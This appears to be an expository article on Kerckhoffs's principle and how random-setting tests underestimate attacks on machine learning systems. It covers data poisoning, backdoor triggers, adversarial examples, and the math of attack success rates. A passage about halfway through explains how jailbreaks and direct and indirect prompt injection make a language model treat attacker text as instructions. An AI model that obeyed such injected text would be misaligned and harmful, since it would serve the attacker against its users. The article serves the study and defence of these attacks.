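# Kerckhoffs's principle and random parameter settings in tests of attacks on learning systems

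## Kerckhoffs's principle and the kinds of attack on learning systems

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule that a system's security must depend only on a small, easily replaced secret, not on hiding how the system works. The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs stated it for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), and engineers later applied it to computer security in general. Researchers who study attacks on machine learning (programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules) often follow it too, and assume the attacker knows the algorithm. In many experiments, they then pick the attacker's targets, data or parameters at random and report the average success rate. Random selection fits poorly with the assumption, because an attacker who knows the algorithm can choose these settings deliberately.

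### A rule for military ciphers

Kerckhoffs was a Dutchman who taught German at the École des Hautes Études Commerciales in Paris. He published his article in a French military journal in two parts, in January and February 1883. Guillot describes it in *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire* as a very complete inventory, about sixty pages long, of the ciphering methods and instruments of the time.

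Kerckhoffs argued that almost any ingenious scheme will do for a few people who exchange letters for a short while, but that an army needs a method that will serve all its commanders for an unlimited time. He set six conditions for such a method. The system must be undecipherable in practice, if not mathematically. It must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without inconvenience. Correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. The system must also suit the telegraph, be portable and workable by one person, and be easy to use.

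People now call the second condition Kerckhoffs's principle. Petitcolas (2023) explains in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that, in its modern wording, security must depend only on the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge.

One of the ciphers in the 1883 article shows the difference between the method and the key. The correspondents choose a keyword, such as ORLEANS, and number its letters by their alphabetical order, which gives 5-6-3-2-1-4-7. They then divide the alphabet into groups of seven letters and use those numbers to substitute letters within each group, so that the first letter becomes the fifth, the second becomes the sixth, the third stays the same, and so on. A turns into E, D into B, and E into A. The message "Votre dépêche a été déchiffrée" (your dispatch has been deciphered) then begins ZSRPA BATACLA. The procedure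 can be public, because an enemy who knows it still lacks the keyword. If the keyword gets out, the correspondents agree on another and have a new alphabet.

The cipher is still weak, even though there are 26 × 25 × … × 1 ways to substitute the letters of the alphabet, about 4 × 10²⁶. A machine that tried a billion of them every second, in random order, would need about six billion years on average to find the right one. A codebreaker can avoid this search because he knows that the method gives every letter one fixed substitute and that E is the most common letter in French, so he looks for the most common letter in the ciphertext. In the Orléans message it is A, which appears nine times among 26 letters. Kerckhoffs concluded that ciphers of this family offer no security at all. A system with a public method therefore needs more than an enormous number of keys; it must also withstand someone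 who uses knowledge of the method to avoid guessing.

The main reason to plan for an attacker who knows the method is that methods leak. By "secret" Kerckhoffs meant the material part of a system, its tables, code dictionaries and machines. He saw no need to imagine corrupt clerks, because if too many people hold this material, any engagement in which one of them takes part can expose it. On this ground alone he condemned the code dictionary that the French army was then using. He also recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain a Spaniard stole General Suchet's cipher, which helped his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. Reverse engineering is the modern counterpart of capture, since anyone who can buy the device or run the program can take it apart and work out what it does. Replacing an exposed method also means giving every user a new dictionary, machine or program, whereas a new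 key may be a single word.

Kerckhoffs wrote that the ability to change keys was essential, but that commanders would be wrong to count on changing them amid the upheavals of a long campaign. Until they did, the enemy could immediately read every dispatch it intercepted under the old key. He wanted keys that were easy to change, and also a cipher that stayed secure while they remained the same. Petitcolas draws a broader lesson from the second and third conditions together, that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have as few as possible and make them easy to replace.

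### "The enemy knows the system"

The American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), turned the rule into the formal assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". He defined a secrecy system as a family of transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ, each of which reversibly turns messages into ciphertexts, together with the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₘ of choosing each one. The key is the choice of one transformation. The enemy is assumed to know the family and the probabilities, but not the key. Secrecy therefore depends on there being other keys the sender could have chosen, so a system with only one transformation has no secrecy.

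One can then calculate how much a secret of this kind protects. If a message in English is encrypted with a random substitution alphabet and the enemy intercepts about fifteen letters, many messages remain about equally plausible, but with fifty letters there is usually only one. Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy is possible, meaning that the ciphertext leaves the enemy's estimate of the message unchanged. It requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages, so the key would be far too long for an officer to memorize.

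Shannon gave two reasons for assuming that the enemy knows the system, even though real codebreakers often do not. First, the assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because uncertainty about the type of cipher can be treated as part of the key. The enemy then assigns probabilities to the types and proceeds as before. Second, the assumption is pessimistic and hence safe, and it is realistic in the long run, "since one must expect his system to be found out eventually". Shannon compared it with the theory of games, where the analyst assumes that the opponent finds out one's strategy.

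Computer scientists restated the rule for their own field in the 1970s. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists eight design principles, including "open design", which holds that protection should depend on the possession of keys or passwords, never on attackers' ignorance. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the relevant page in *Principles*, for a university course. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that separating the mechanism from the keys lets many reviewers examine the mechanism without endangering anybody, and lets sceptical users check it for themselves. They also thought it unrealistic to keep a widely distributed system secret.

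The opposite practice, relying on the attacker's ignorance of the design, is called security through obscurity. Saltzer and Schroeder recorded a position between the two in a footnote. Some people, particularly those used to military security, accept that a mechanism must not depend on ignorance but would still keep the design secret, because secrecy makes an attack harder and especially increases the risk of detection. This is compatible with Kerckhoffs's second condition, which, as he worded it, requires only that publication do no harm. Kerckhoffs himself went further and wanted a procedure that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

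### Where attacks enter a learning system

A learning system has more places to attack than a cipher. The makers of a spam filter, for example, collect training data, which are old emails, each labeled "spam" or "legitimate". A training algorithm then adjusts the numerical parameters of a model until the model's own labels match the given ones as closely as possible. Finally, the makers deploy the trained model, meaning they use it on new, unlabeled mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks partly by the stage at which they occur.

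In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or changes training data so that the trained model makes the errors he wants. A spammer might, for instance, open accounts with a mail provider and mark his own advertisements as legitimate. Some poisoning attacks aim to make the model useless for everyone, and others aim to change its answer for a few chosen inputs. A third kind, the backdoor, plants a pattern in some of the training data, such as a small white square in the corner of images, so that the model later gives the attacker's preferred answer whenever an input contains that pattern. A backdoor attacker needs access to the data both during training and in use.

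Other attackers leave the training alone and alter the input to the finished model. The altered input, called an adversarial example, closely resembles the original, but the model gets it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that a vision system misread as speed limit signs. Such attacks became famous from 2014 onwards through work on image recognition, but *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) traces them back to 2004 work on spam filters, in which a few careful changes of wording got a message past the filter while keeping it readable.

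In membership inference, the attacker queries the deployed model, without changing it or its training data, to find out whether a particular record was used in training. This can work because a model often fits its training records slightly better than new ones. Membership itself can be sensitive. If a model was trained on the records of an addiction clinic's patients, for example, membership reveals that a person was treated there, which a patient would want to hide.

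Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have brought two further kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Developers restrict what a model will produce, for example by training it to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that lets a user get around those restrictions. Prompt injection is possible because an application typically joins its own trusted instructions and text from less trusted sources into one input, so an attacker can write text that the model treats as instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types this text in himself. In indirect prompt injection, he hides it in a web page, document or email that the model reads later, perhaps while working for somebody else, who may be the victim.

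### Measuring an attack

How strong an attack is depends on who carries it out, so security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Biggio and Roli divide it into goal, knowledge and capability. For the spam filter, the goal might be to get advertisements into inboxes, and the capability might be to add words to a message without removing the sales pitch. Knowledge ranges from white-box (everything about the model, including its parameters) through grey-box (some of it) to black-box (little or nothing beyond the ability to send inputs and see the outputs). It is harder to say what would serve as the key in a learning system than in a cipher.

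Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which it reaches its goal. These two shares can differ widely. An attacker who tries each of a hundred forbidden requests ten times, and succeeds once with each, has a success rate of 10 per cent of attempts but 100 per cent of requests. In membership inference, if half the records in the test come from the training data, a coin toss is right half the time, so a success rate of 50 per cent is no better than chance.

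Many published attack success rates come from what may be called a random-setting test. The experimenter randomly draws the attacker's settings (the things he could choose), his situation (the conditions he encounters but does not choose), or both, and reports the mean success. For example, Biggio and Roli describe how spammers padded their messages with "good words", words typical of legitimate mail that they guessed at random from a reference vocabulary. Suppose a tester takes 1,000 spam messages that the filter catches, adds twenty random words from such a vocabulary to each, and finds that 80 now get through. The attack success rate is 8 per cent of messages.

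These invented figures illustrate a real difficulty. The 8 per cent is an average over random choices of words, but a spammer who knows the filter's parameters can find the twenty words that count most in a message's favour and put them in every message. His success rate could be anywhere from a little above 8 per cent to nearly 100, and the tester's figure alone is not enough to determine it.

The field's own theory expects the attacker to choose the best settings he can. In Biggio and Roli's framework, the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability define an optimisation problem, and the attack to worry about is its solution. They value the white-box case because it allows a worst-case evaluation, with empirical upper bounds on the damage. In a cipher, the defender draws the key at random so that the enemy cannot predict it. The settings drawn at random in the spam test are ones the attacker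 would choose, and an attacker who knows the algorithm has no obvious reason to choose them at random.

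## What the attacker is assumed to know and what the defender may keep secret

An attacker who knows a spam filter's learning algorithm does not yet know which words will get his message through, because the same algorithm produces different parameters from different emails. To find the best words, he needs either the parameters themselves or the training data and random bits, which would let him repeat the training and get the same parameters. Random bits are the random numbers a computer draws while it trains or runs a model, for instance to shuffle the data or add noise to an input.

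Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the attacker knows the algorithm and the defender may keep a key secret. Some researchers who cite the principle assume the attacker also knows the training data, the parameters and the random bits, while others let the defender keep one or more of these secret.

### Where researchers draw the line

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a simple intrusion detector. The detector represents network traffic as points, averages the normal ones to get a centre, and raises an alarm when a new point lies further than a radius r from that centre. Because normal traffic changes, the detector keeps updating the centre with the points it accepts. An attacker can therefore send harmless-looking points that drag the centre towards the malicious traffic he plans to send. The best place for each point is at the edge of the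 accepted region, on the line from the centre to his goal. Suppose each new point has a weight of one in a thousand in the average, the goal lies 3r from the centre, and no other traffic arrives in between. Each poisoned point then moves the centre by r/1,000, and after 2,000 of them the detector accepts the malicious traffic.

The attacker must know where the centre is at every step to place his points this well. Kloft and Laskov assume that he knows the algorithm, citing Kerckhoffs's principle, and admit that the training data or the learned model may be harder to get. But someone who listens in on the same application sees approximately the data that the detector learns from, so they assume that he knows the current model precisely throughout the attack. This assumption is somewhat stronger than their argument supports, because listening in would reveal the centre only approximately. It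 also doesn't cover the detector's random choices. In one variant, the detector drops a random old point whenever it adds a new one, and an attacker who knows the current centre cannot tell which point will be dropped next.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, assume that the attacker knows the defender's algorithm and all the clean training data, meaning the data before he adds his own. They concede that this may seem generous, but argue that relying on secrecy is widely considered poor practice, citing Kerckhoffs, and that a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details he needs. Both reasons apply better to the algorithm than to the data. For example, an attacker could work out how a spam filter works without recovering the emails used to train it.

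Assuming that the attacker has seen all the data makes more sense given the aim of calculating an upper bound on the error that any attacker could cause. A bound that holds against such an attacker also holds against one who has seen less, though it may overstate the damage the second could do. The results of the attacks may overstate it too. In a collection of film reviews, adding 3 per cent poisoned data raised the classifier's error on test reviews from 12 to 23 per cent. That attacker had access to the clean reviews, and one without them might do nearly as well or much worse.

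*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes attackers by which of four things they know: the training data, the features (the measurements used to represent each example), the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. The list does not include random bits. An attacker with perfect knowledge (the white-box case) knows all four. An attacker with limited knowledge usually knows the features and the algorithm but not the data, so he collects substitute data from a similar source, trains his own copy of the model and designs his attack against the copy. If he has the data but does not know the algorithm, he trains a substitute learner instead.

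They also include in this last group an attacker who knows the algorithm but cannot work out the best attack against it, and so designs one against an easier algorithm. The best attack is hard to work out in data poisoning because, for every set of poisoned points he considers, the attacker has to find which model the training would produce and then how many errors that model would make. He therefore has one optimisation problem inside another. Earlier researchers had a mathematical shortcut for the inner problem, but it worked only for a limited class of algorithms, and neural networks were too complex for it. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues found a method that needs less computation, which traces the training steps backwards to see how the final error depends on each poisoned point. By their account, this gave the first poisoning attack that could target neural networks without using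 a substitute algorithm. How neural networks learn had been public knowledge long before then, but that knowledge had not been enough to compute this attack.

### Two tests for a secret

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) offer a way to tell a proper key from mere obscurity when testing defences against adversarial examples. They think it unreasonable to expect a defence algorithm to stay secret, even when the attacker can only send queries. They still allow a defender to withhold a small amount of information with justification. Such a secret should generally be easy to replace, like Kerckhoffs's key, and non-extractable, meaning that an attacker cannot learn anything about it by querying the system.

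They accept randomness drawn afresh for each input, as long as the attacker is assumed to know its distribution, but not a single random vector that the system adds to all its outputs. Suppose a known model gives a picture the scores 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and the defended version returns 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3. The attacker subtracts the first set from the second, finds the vector (0.2, −0.1, 0.2), and can remove it from every later answer. The defender can easily draw a new vector, but the attacker can find that one with one more query.

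Carlini and colleagues give only these two examples, but the same tests apply to other things defenders hide. Training data usually do badly on these tests. A hospital cannot give its patients new medical histories after a leak, and even where fresh data exist, collecting them takes time. Queries to the finished model also reveal something about the data, as membership inference shows. But a poisoner acts before training, when there may be no model to query, so a defender can sometimes hide the data from the poisoner even if they leak later.

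A defence that works only while its model's weights (the parameters of a neural network) are hidden has a poor key. Replacing the weights means training the model again, which costs little for a spam filter but a great deal for a large language model. New weights may not help much either. Muñoz-González and colleagues found that poisoned data designed against one learning algorithm can also harm others, and if attacks carry over between algorithms, one designed against the old weights may well work against the new ones. Weights are also not safe from queries, because an attacker can use machine learning to reverse-engineer a deployed classifier, as Kloft and Laskov point out.

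An unpublished test set is a harder case. An evaluator may hide the correct answers so that developers cannot train their models on them, and the attacker is then a developer who wants a better score than his model deserves. The evaluator can replace the test if he can write more questions of the same kind. Whether the developer can extract the answers depends on how the evaluator reports the results. Suppose developers can see the test's 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the evaluator tells them exactly how many answers were right. A developer can submit a set of answers, then change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. After 1,001 submissions, he knows every answer. If the evaluator allows only a few submissions or rounds the scores, developers learn much less.

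### Randomness when the model is in use

A secret can pass both tests and still protect very little. With a good cipher, an enemy who guesses the wrong key learns nothing about the message. When a classifier adds random noise to its input, however, most draws of the noise may lead to the same answer, in which case the attacker doesn't need to know the draw.

The attacker can also submit the same input repeatedly, since he needs only one wrong answer. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If the classifier labels the input correctly with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, it gets all N tries right with probability pᴺ. For p = 0.99 and N = 100 this is about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63 per cent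 chance of at least one success. If the designer instead draws the noise once and keeps it, the classifier always gives the same answer for a given input, so repetition doesn't help the attacker. On average the two versions are equally accurate at the first try, but the randomised one's chance of being right every time can only fall with further tries.

They demonstrated it on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. For each test image in a standard collection of small photographs, they classified 100,000 noisy copies and divided the results into separate votes. No attacker had altered the images. As the number of permitted tries rose, the randomised version began to do worse than the fixed one, even with the 100 copies per vote that its inventors had used. The calculation assumes that tries are easy to make and carry no risk.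 It would apply to someone testing malware against a free online scanner, but much less to someone whose account gets blocked after the third failure.

If the designer fixes the noise and keeps it secret, the system is a keyed classifier. The defender draws a secret once, such as a noise pattern or a reordering of an image's pixels, and uses it for all inputs until changing it. Repeating the same input no longer helps the attacker, but an input that fools the model once will keep working until the key changes. The attacker may also be able to find such an input from the model's outputs without learning the key, much as a codebreaker can read a substitution cipher without trying every key.

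Hiding the noise seems to add little protection in smoothing. Lucas and colleagues tested smoothing with fixed noise that the attacker knew and with fresh noise that he could not foresee. They attacked both with projected gradient descent, a standard white-box method that changes the input in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's error. Once a vote included about five noisy copies, the attack did essentially as well against fresh noise as against fixed noise. They found nearly identical results for a defence that adds noise and then nudges the image towards what is typical under its model.

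DiffPure, by contrast, did lose accuracy when its noise was fixed. This defence adds noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to remove both the added noise and the attacker's changes. Under attack, it classified 88 per cent of the images correctly with fresh noise but 67 per cent with one fixed noise pattern, so the share of errors rose from 12 to 33 per cent. Alternating between two patterns raised accuracy to 83 per cent, and three patterns matched the result with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning, which is fair, but a near tripling of the errors is hard to dismiss. It is less clear whether varying the noise protects the images or mainly disrupts this kind of attack. An attacker who knew the three patterns could try to design changes that survive all of them.

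Lucas and colleagues advise designers to avoid randomness whenever possible. They acknowledge that it hinders attackers who depend on queries, and that smoothing needs it for its certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. If the noise pattern is fixed and known, the proof behind this guarantee no longer holds, although the measured robustness hardly changes.

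### Randomness during training

The case for randomness is stronger in training. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who sees the whole training sample and the one example the model will have to label. The attacker may change a fraction η of the sample to make the model mislabel that example. In the simplest case, the learner sees a record of past coin tosses and must predict one more, whose result the attacker already knows.

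Suppose the coin is fair, the record has 10,000 tosses, and the attacker may change 100 of them. Without an attacker, any learner would be wrong half the time. Under attack, a learner that predicts whichever side came up more often is wrong about 98 per cent of the time. One side usually leads by fewer than 200 tosses, and changing 100 shifts the difference by 200, so the attacker can nearly always produce the majority he wants. Hanneke and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that every deterministic learner has a weakness of this kind when no available rule fits the data perfectly.

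A randomised learner can pick 101 tosses at random from the record and predict the majority among them. On average, the selection includes only one of the attacker's 100 changes. If the next toss will be heads, the attacker can lower the share of heads in the record from about 50 to 49 per cent. The selection then has a majority of heads about 42 per cent of the time, so the learner is wrong 58 per cent of the time instead of 98.

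For learning problems in general, Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the best possible learner has an excess error of about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, compared with the best rule available without poisoning. The VC dimension d measures how flexible the available rules are, as the largest number of examples they can label in every possible combination.

The 58 per cent depends on the attacker not seeing the random bits. If he knows which 101 tosses the learner will look at, he can make his changes there, and 51 changes are always enough to make the learner wrong. But Chornomaz and colleagues prove that randomness can protect a learner even when the attacker sees the random bits. For every learning rule that achieves some level of error against attackers who cannot see the bits, they construct another that does at least as well against attackers who can.

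For the coin, the new learner uses the entire record to calculate the probability that a random selection would have a majority of heads. It then draws a number r between 0 and 1 and predicts heads if r is no greater than that probability. Suppose again that the next toss will be heads and that the attacker can push the probability down from 0.50 to 0.42. If r is below 0.42, no change he can make will cause the learner to predict wrongly. If r is above 0.42, turning 100 heads into tails is enough to ensure a wrong prediction, and he would have done that without seeing r. He therefore succeeds 58 per cent of the time whether or not he sees r.

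The theorem does not make every randomised learner safe, as the 101 tosses show; someone has to build and deploy the new version. The distribution of the data must also be fixed before anyone draws the random bits r, and the guarantee is an average over targets drawn from that distribution. An attacker who saw r before choosing among many targets might pick one for which r suits him. Within those limits, the defender does not need to keep r secret. This is consistent with the result of Lucas and colleagues, whose attacker gets a new draw with every query, because the poisoner here gets only one. If he could make the learner retrain with fresh bits as often as he liked, his chances would add up in the same way.

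### Poisoners who see the data and poisoners who do not

The attacker with the coin saw the entire record. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, ask how much it is worth to him to see the data. They study feature selection, for example finding which of many measurements on a group of patients are related to the severity of a disease. A common method, the Lasso, chooses coefficients θ, one for each measurement, that minimise

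‖Y − Xθ‖² + 2λ‖θ‖₁

where X holds the patients' measurements, Y the severity of their disease, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large coefficients. The penalty makes many coefficients exactly zero, and the method selects the measurements that remain. The attacker, perhaps a drug company that wants an irrelevant gene to look important, adds k invented patients of limited size (otherwise a single extreme one could decide the result). He succeeds if the selection changes.

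Deng and colleagues compare two versions of this game that differ only in the order of events. The data-oblivious attacker knows the algorithm and the exact probability distribution of the data, but must commit to his invented patients before the real ones are drawn. The data-aware attacker sees the real patients first. They prove that the gap between the two attackers can be as wide as one likes. For example, there is a problem in which no data-oblivious attacker succeeds more than 1 per cent of the time, while a data-aware attacker succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time.

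The proof relies on chance correlations in the sample. With few patients and very many measurements, some irrelevant measurement will almost certainly match the disease so well that a small influence gets it selected. A data-aware attacker finds that measurement and uses all his invented patients to promote it. A data-oblivious attacker knows that such a measurement probably exists, but as far as he knows, each one is equally likely to be it. He has to guess, because the overall size of each invented patient's measurements is limited, and promoting every candidate would spread the effect too thin.

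This guess is a random choice of setting, and here the attacker can do no better. Testing the attack with random settings would measure this attacker's strength quite accurately, but it would badly underestimate the data-aware attacker with the same algorithm and budget.

Deng and colleagues also measured how the attack improves with partial knowledge. They generated 300 rows of artificial data with 500,000 features, showed the attacker a random part of the rows, and had him attack the feature that looked weakest in that part. Only the choice of feature varied with the attacker's knowledge; the form of the invented rows stayed the same. An attacker who saw nothing needed many more invented rows on average than one who saw everything. In two sets of gene data, one with 187 smokers and 19,993 genes, even half of the data was not enough to identify the weakest feature. In a collection of handwritten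 digits, where the features were pixels, the number of rows needed fell much faster as the attacker saw more. Deng and colleagues attribute this difference to noise. In the cleaner digit data, a part resembles the whole, so substitute data should serve an attacker well, whereas the weakest feature in the gene data depends on which patients are in the sample.

They argue that hiding the data is not security through obscurity, because the attacker knows the algorithm and the distribution and lacks only the outcome of a random draw, as he would with a key. The comparison is apt in the theorem, where the defender can always draw another sample, but a hospital with 187 patients cannot do that. In some systems, though, the data-oblivious attacker is the realistic one. For example, several hospitals might jointly train a model through a cryptographic protocol that lets each see only its own records,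 and a dishonest hospital would then have to poison the model without seeing the others' patients. The same assumption would be unsafe against Kloft and Laskov's attacker, who can listen to the network. The theorem proves that the gap can be large for one method and a distribution chosen for the purpose, so the gap in any other system has to be measured.

### The omnipotent programmer

Deng and colleagues limit what the attacker knows but not how clever he is. Most theoretical work does the same, and Pavlovic (2011) objects to this in *Gaming security by obscurity*. Shannon's enemy had unlimited computing power. In the 1970s Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman replaced him with one whose computers have limits, which made modern cryptography possible. But Pavlovic argues that cryptographers still tacitly assume an "omnipotent programmer", an attacker who will find any practical attack that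 exists.

He proposes to measure the difficulty of finding an attack separately from the difficulty of running it. Computational complexity counts the steps a program takes to run. His "logical complexity" counts, roughly, the steps needed to derive the attack program from a description of the system. His example is an imaginary cipher that nobody could break without also proving that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it, despite a million-dollar prize for settling the question. An attack on the cipher might exist, and might even run in seconds, but a bank account protected by the cipher would still be fairly safe because finding the attack would require that proof.

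Pavlovic presents this as a contradiction of Kerckhoffs's principle, but he rejects only part of it. He accepts that reverse engineering generally works and assumes that the attacker has the system's code, but he disputes that having the code means having the attack. The poisoning of neural networks supports him, since the method was public and the attack still had to be invented. His remedy is less convincing, because he defines logical complexity only in outline, leaves important details to future work, and has no real system whose attacks are provably hard to find.

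The usual reply to his objection is that an attack has to be found only once. After that, people who could never have discovered it can run it, while the defence may remain in use for years. Pavlovic's own account of DVDs illustrates this. The discs were encrypted to prevent copying, but each disc had to carry its key for players to read it, so the protection depended on hiding where the key was. Programmers who wanted to watch DVDs on Linux computers worked out the system. The industry's licensing body sued people for writing and distributing the decryption software, in a case that was dismissed in 2004.

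This story also partly supports Pavlovic. The encryption was so weak that any computer fast enough to play a DVD could find the key in 18 seconds by trying every possibility. Someone had published that attack before the Linux software appeared, but it seemed too obscure for everyday use, so obscurity protected the system for a while even after the attack was public. Pavlovic considers it normal for obscurity to wear out from time to time and for the defender to restore it with new features or lawsuits. That may be tolerable for a mail provider that can change its filter overnight. But the film studios could not change the discs they had already sold, and a developer who has published a model's weights cannot change the copies other people have downloaded.

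## What a test with random settings measures

Even when an attack is public, the attacker still has to choose its settings, and the best settings may differ between victims. The "success rate" of padding spam with good words could therefore mean how often the attack works with randomly chosen words, with the single list that works best across all filters, or with the best list for each filter.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare published attack success rates with the results of clinical trials. A trial's survival rate matters to doctors because it estimates survival in a wider group of patients, and an attack success rate likewise estimates something beyond the attempts in the experiment. They want researchers to define that quantity before comparing rates, by specifying what counts as success, which distribution the attacker's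 goals come from, and under what conditions the attacker works. They found comparisons in well-known work on jailbreaks that are much like the mistake of comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

### Four success rates for the same attack

Let p(a, s) be the probability that an attack with setting a succeeds in situation s. This probability accounts for any randomness after the attacker chooses the setting, such as the random sampling of a chatbot's words. If the attacker may try ten times, the whole series counts as one setting, and p(a, s) is the probability that at least one try succeeds.

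Suppose a spammer has two lists of padding words, one medical (a₁) and one financial (a₂), and sends equal amounts of mail to a hospital (s₁) and a bank (s₂). These are invented probabilities of getting a message through:

| | Hospital, s₁ | Bank, s₂ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical words, a₁ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Financial words, a₂ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Better list for each recipient | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

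A tester who draws the list and the recipient at random, with equal chances, measures the mean of the four probabilities, 0.45. A spammer who has to use the same list for everyone does best with the medical words, which get through half the time. If he knows where each message is going, he can send medical words to the hospital and financial words to the bank, and succeed 75 per cent of the time. If he can also choose the recipient, he writes only to the hospital and succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

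In symbols, E stands for the average over the variable in its subscript and max for the highest value:

| Quantity | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | Eₐ Eₛ p(a, s) | 0.45 |
| Best single setting | maxₐ Eₛ p(a, s) | 0.50 |
| Tailored success | Eₛ maxₐ p(a, s) | 0.75 |
| Maximum | maxₐ maxₛ p(a, s) | 0.90 |

Success with the best single setting and tailored success are both optimal success, but for attackers who know different things. An attacker who uses the best single setting knows only how often he will meet each situation, while one who tailors the setting knows which situation he is in.

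The four values always come in this order, though some may be equal. Average success is the average of each setting's mean (0.50 and 0.40 here), and an average never exceeds the highest number that goes into it, so it cannot exceed the best single setting. For the next step, call the best single setting a*. In every situation,

p(a*, s) ≤ maxₐ p(a, s)

because a* is itself one of the settings on offer. Averaging both sides over the situations gives the best single setting on the left and tailored success on the right. Finally, the best probability in any one situation is at most the maximum over all of them, so the average of these best probabilities is too. Together:

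Eₐ Eₛ p(a, s) ≤ maxₐ Eₛ p(a, s) ≤ Eₛ maxₐ p(a, s) ≤ maxₐ maxₛ p(a, s)

The first inequality assumes that the tester draws settings independently of situations. A tester who sent the medical words mostly to the hospital could measure more than 0.50, but would be testing a partly tailored attack.

The gap between the values depends on the attack. With a combination lock that has 1,000 possible codes, the situation is the correct code and the setting is the attacker's one guess. Average success is 0.001, and the best single setting does no better, since every guess is equally good. Tailored success is 1. If instead one word out of 1,000 gets every message past every filter and the other 999 never work, the best single setting succeeds every time, but average success is still 0.001, so a tester who reports only the average can't show that the filters are useless and the lock is good.

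When there are few settings, average success does set some upper limit on tailored success and on the success of the best single setting. If a tester draws from n equally likely settings, the highest probability of success in any situation is at most the sum of all n probabilities, which is n times their mean. Tailored success and the success of the best single setting are therefore at most n times average success. With two lists of words, this limits the informed spammer's probability of success to 0.90. With 1,000 words and an average of 0.001, the limit is 1, so any probability of success is possible.

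In research on adversarial examples, the situation is usually a picture x with its correct label y, and the setting is a small change δ to the picture. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, give two formulas for how badly a classifier h does, where the loss ℓ measures how wrong its answer is:

mean over (x, y) of [ mean over δ of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ]

mean over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ]

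If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the first is average success and the second is tailored success. Carlini and colleagues point out that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate the average, but that random sampling can't estimate the worst case. Testers have to search for it with an attack algorithm. The result is a lower bound on tailored success, because a better search might fool the classifier on more pictures.

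Carlini and colleagues also recommend that testers who use several attack methods on a defence count a picture as successfully attacked if any of the methods works on it, instead of reporting only the most successful method's score. If two methods each work on 60 pictures out of 100, the most successful one scores 60 per cent, but together they may work on all 100. In practice, they say, the two figures are often very close. A likely reason is that a method such as projected gradient descent already tailors its changes to each picture. A "setting" can thus be a fixed change or a procedure for finding changes. The best single procedure may work on nearly as many pictures as choosing the best setting for each picture, even where the best single fixed change would work on very few.

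### What the attacker knows before he chooses

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, everything that the threat model lets the attacker know already has its actual value when he looks for the best setting. He averages only over what he cannot know, which is the secret and any later chance. Write p(a, s, k) for the probability of success when the defender's secret is k. If the attacker knows the situation but not the secret, his optimal success is

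Eₛ maxₐ Eₖ p(a, s, k)

and if he knows the secret as well, it is

Eₛ Eₖ maxₐ p(a, s, k).

The second is never smaller than the first, for the same reason that tailored success is never below success at the best single setting. If the defender can reasonably keep the secret, the difference between the two measures how much protection it gives. If the hospital and the bank were instead two equally likely keys, secrecy would reduce the attacker's success from 0.75 to 0.50. With the combination lock, secrecy reduces it from 1 to 0.001, and the attacker, like the data-oblivious poisoner, can do no better than a random guess.

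With partial knowledge, the spammer's success rate usually falls between the rates for no knowledge and full knowledge. Suppose he has a clue to where each message is going, and the clue is right 80 per cent of the time for either recipient. When it points to the hospital, the medical words succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. When it points to the bank, the financial words succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. His overall success rate is 0.63. A clue that is right only 55 per cent of the time doesn't help him, because the medical words remain the better choice even when it points to the bank, at 0.46 against 0.42.

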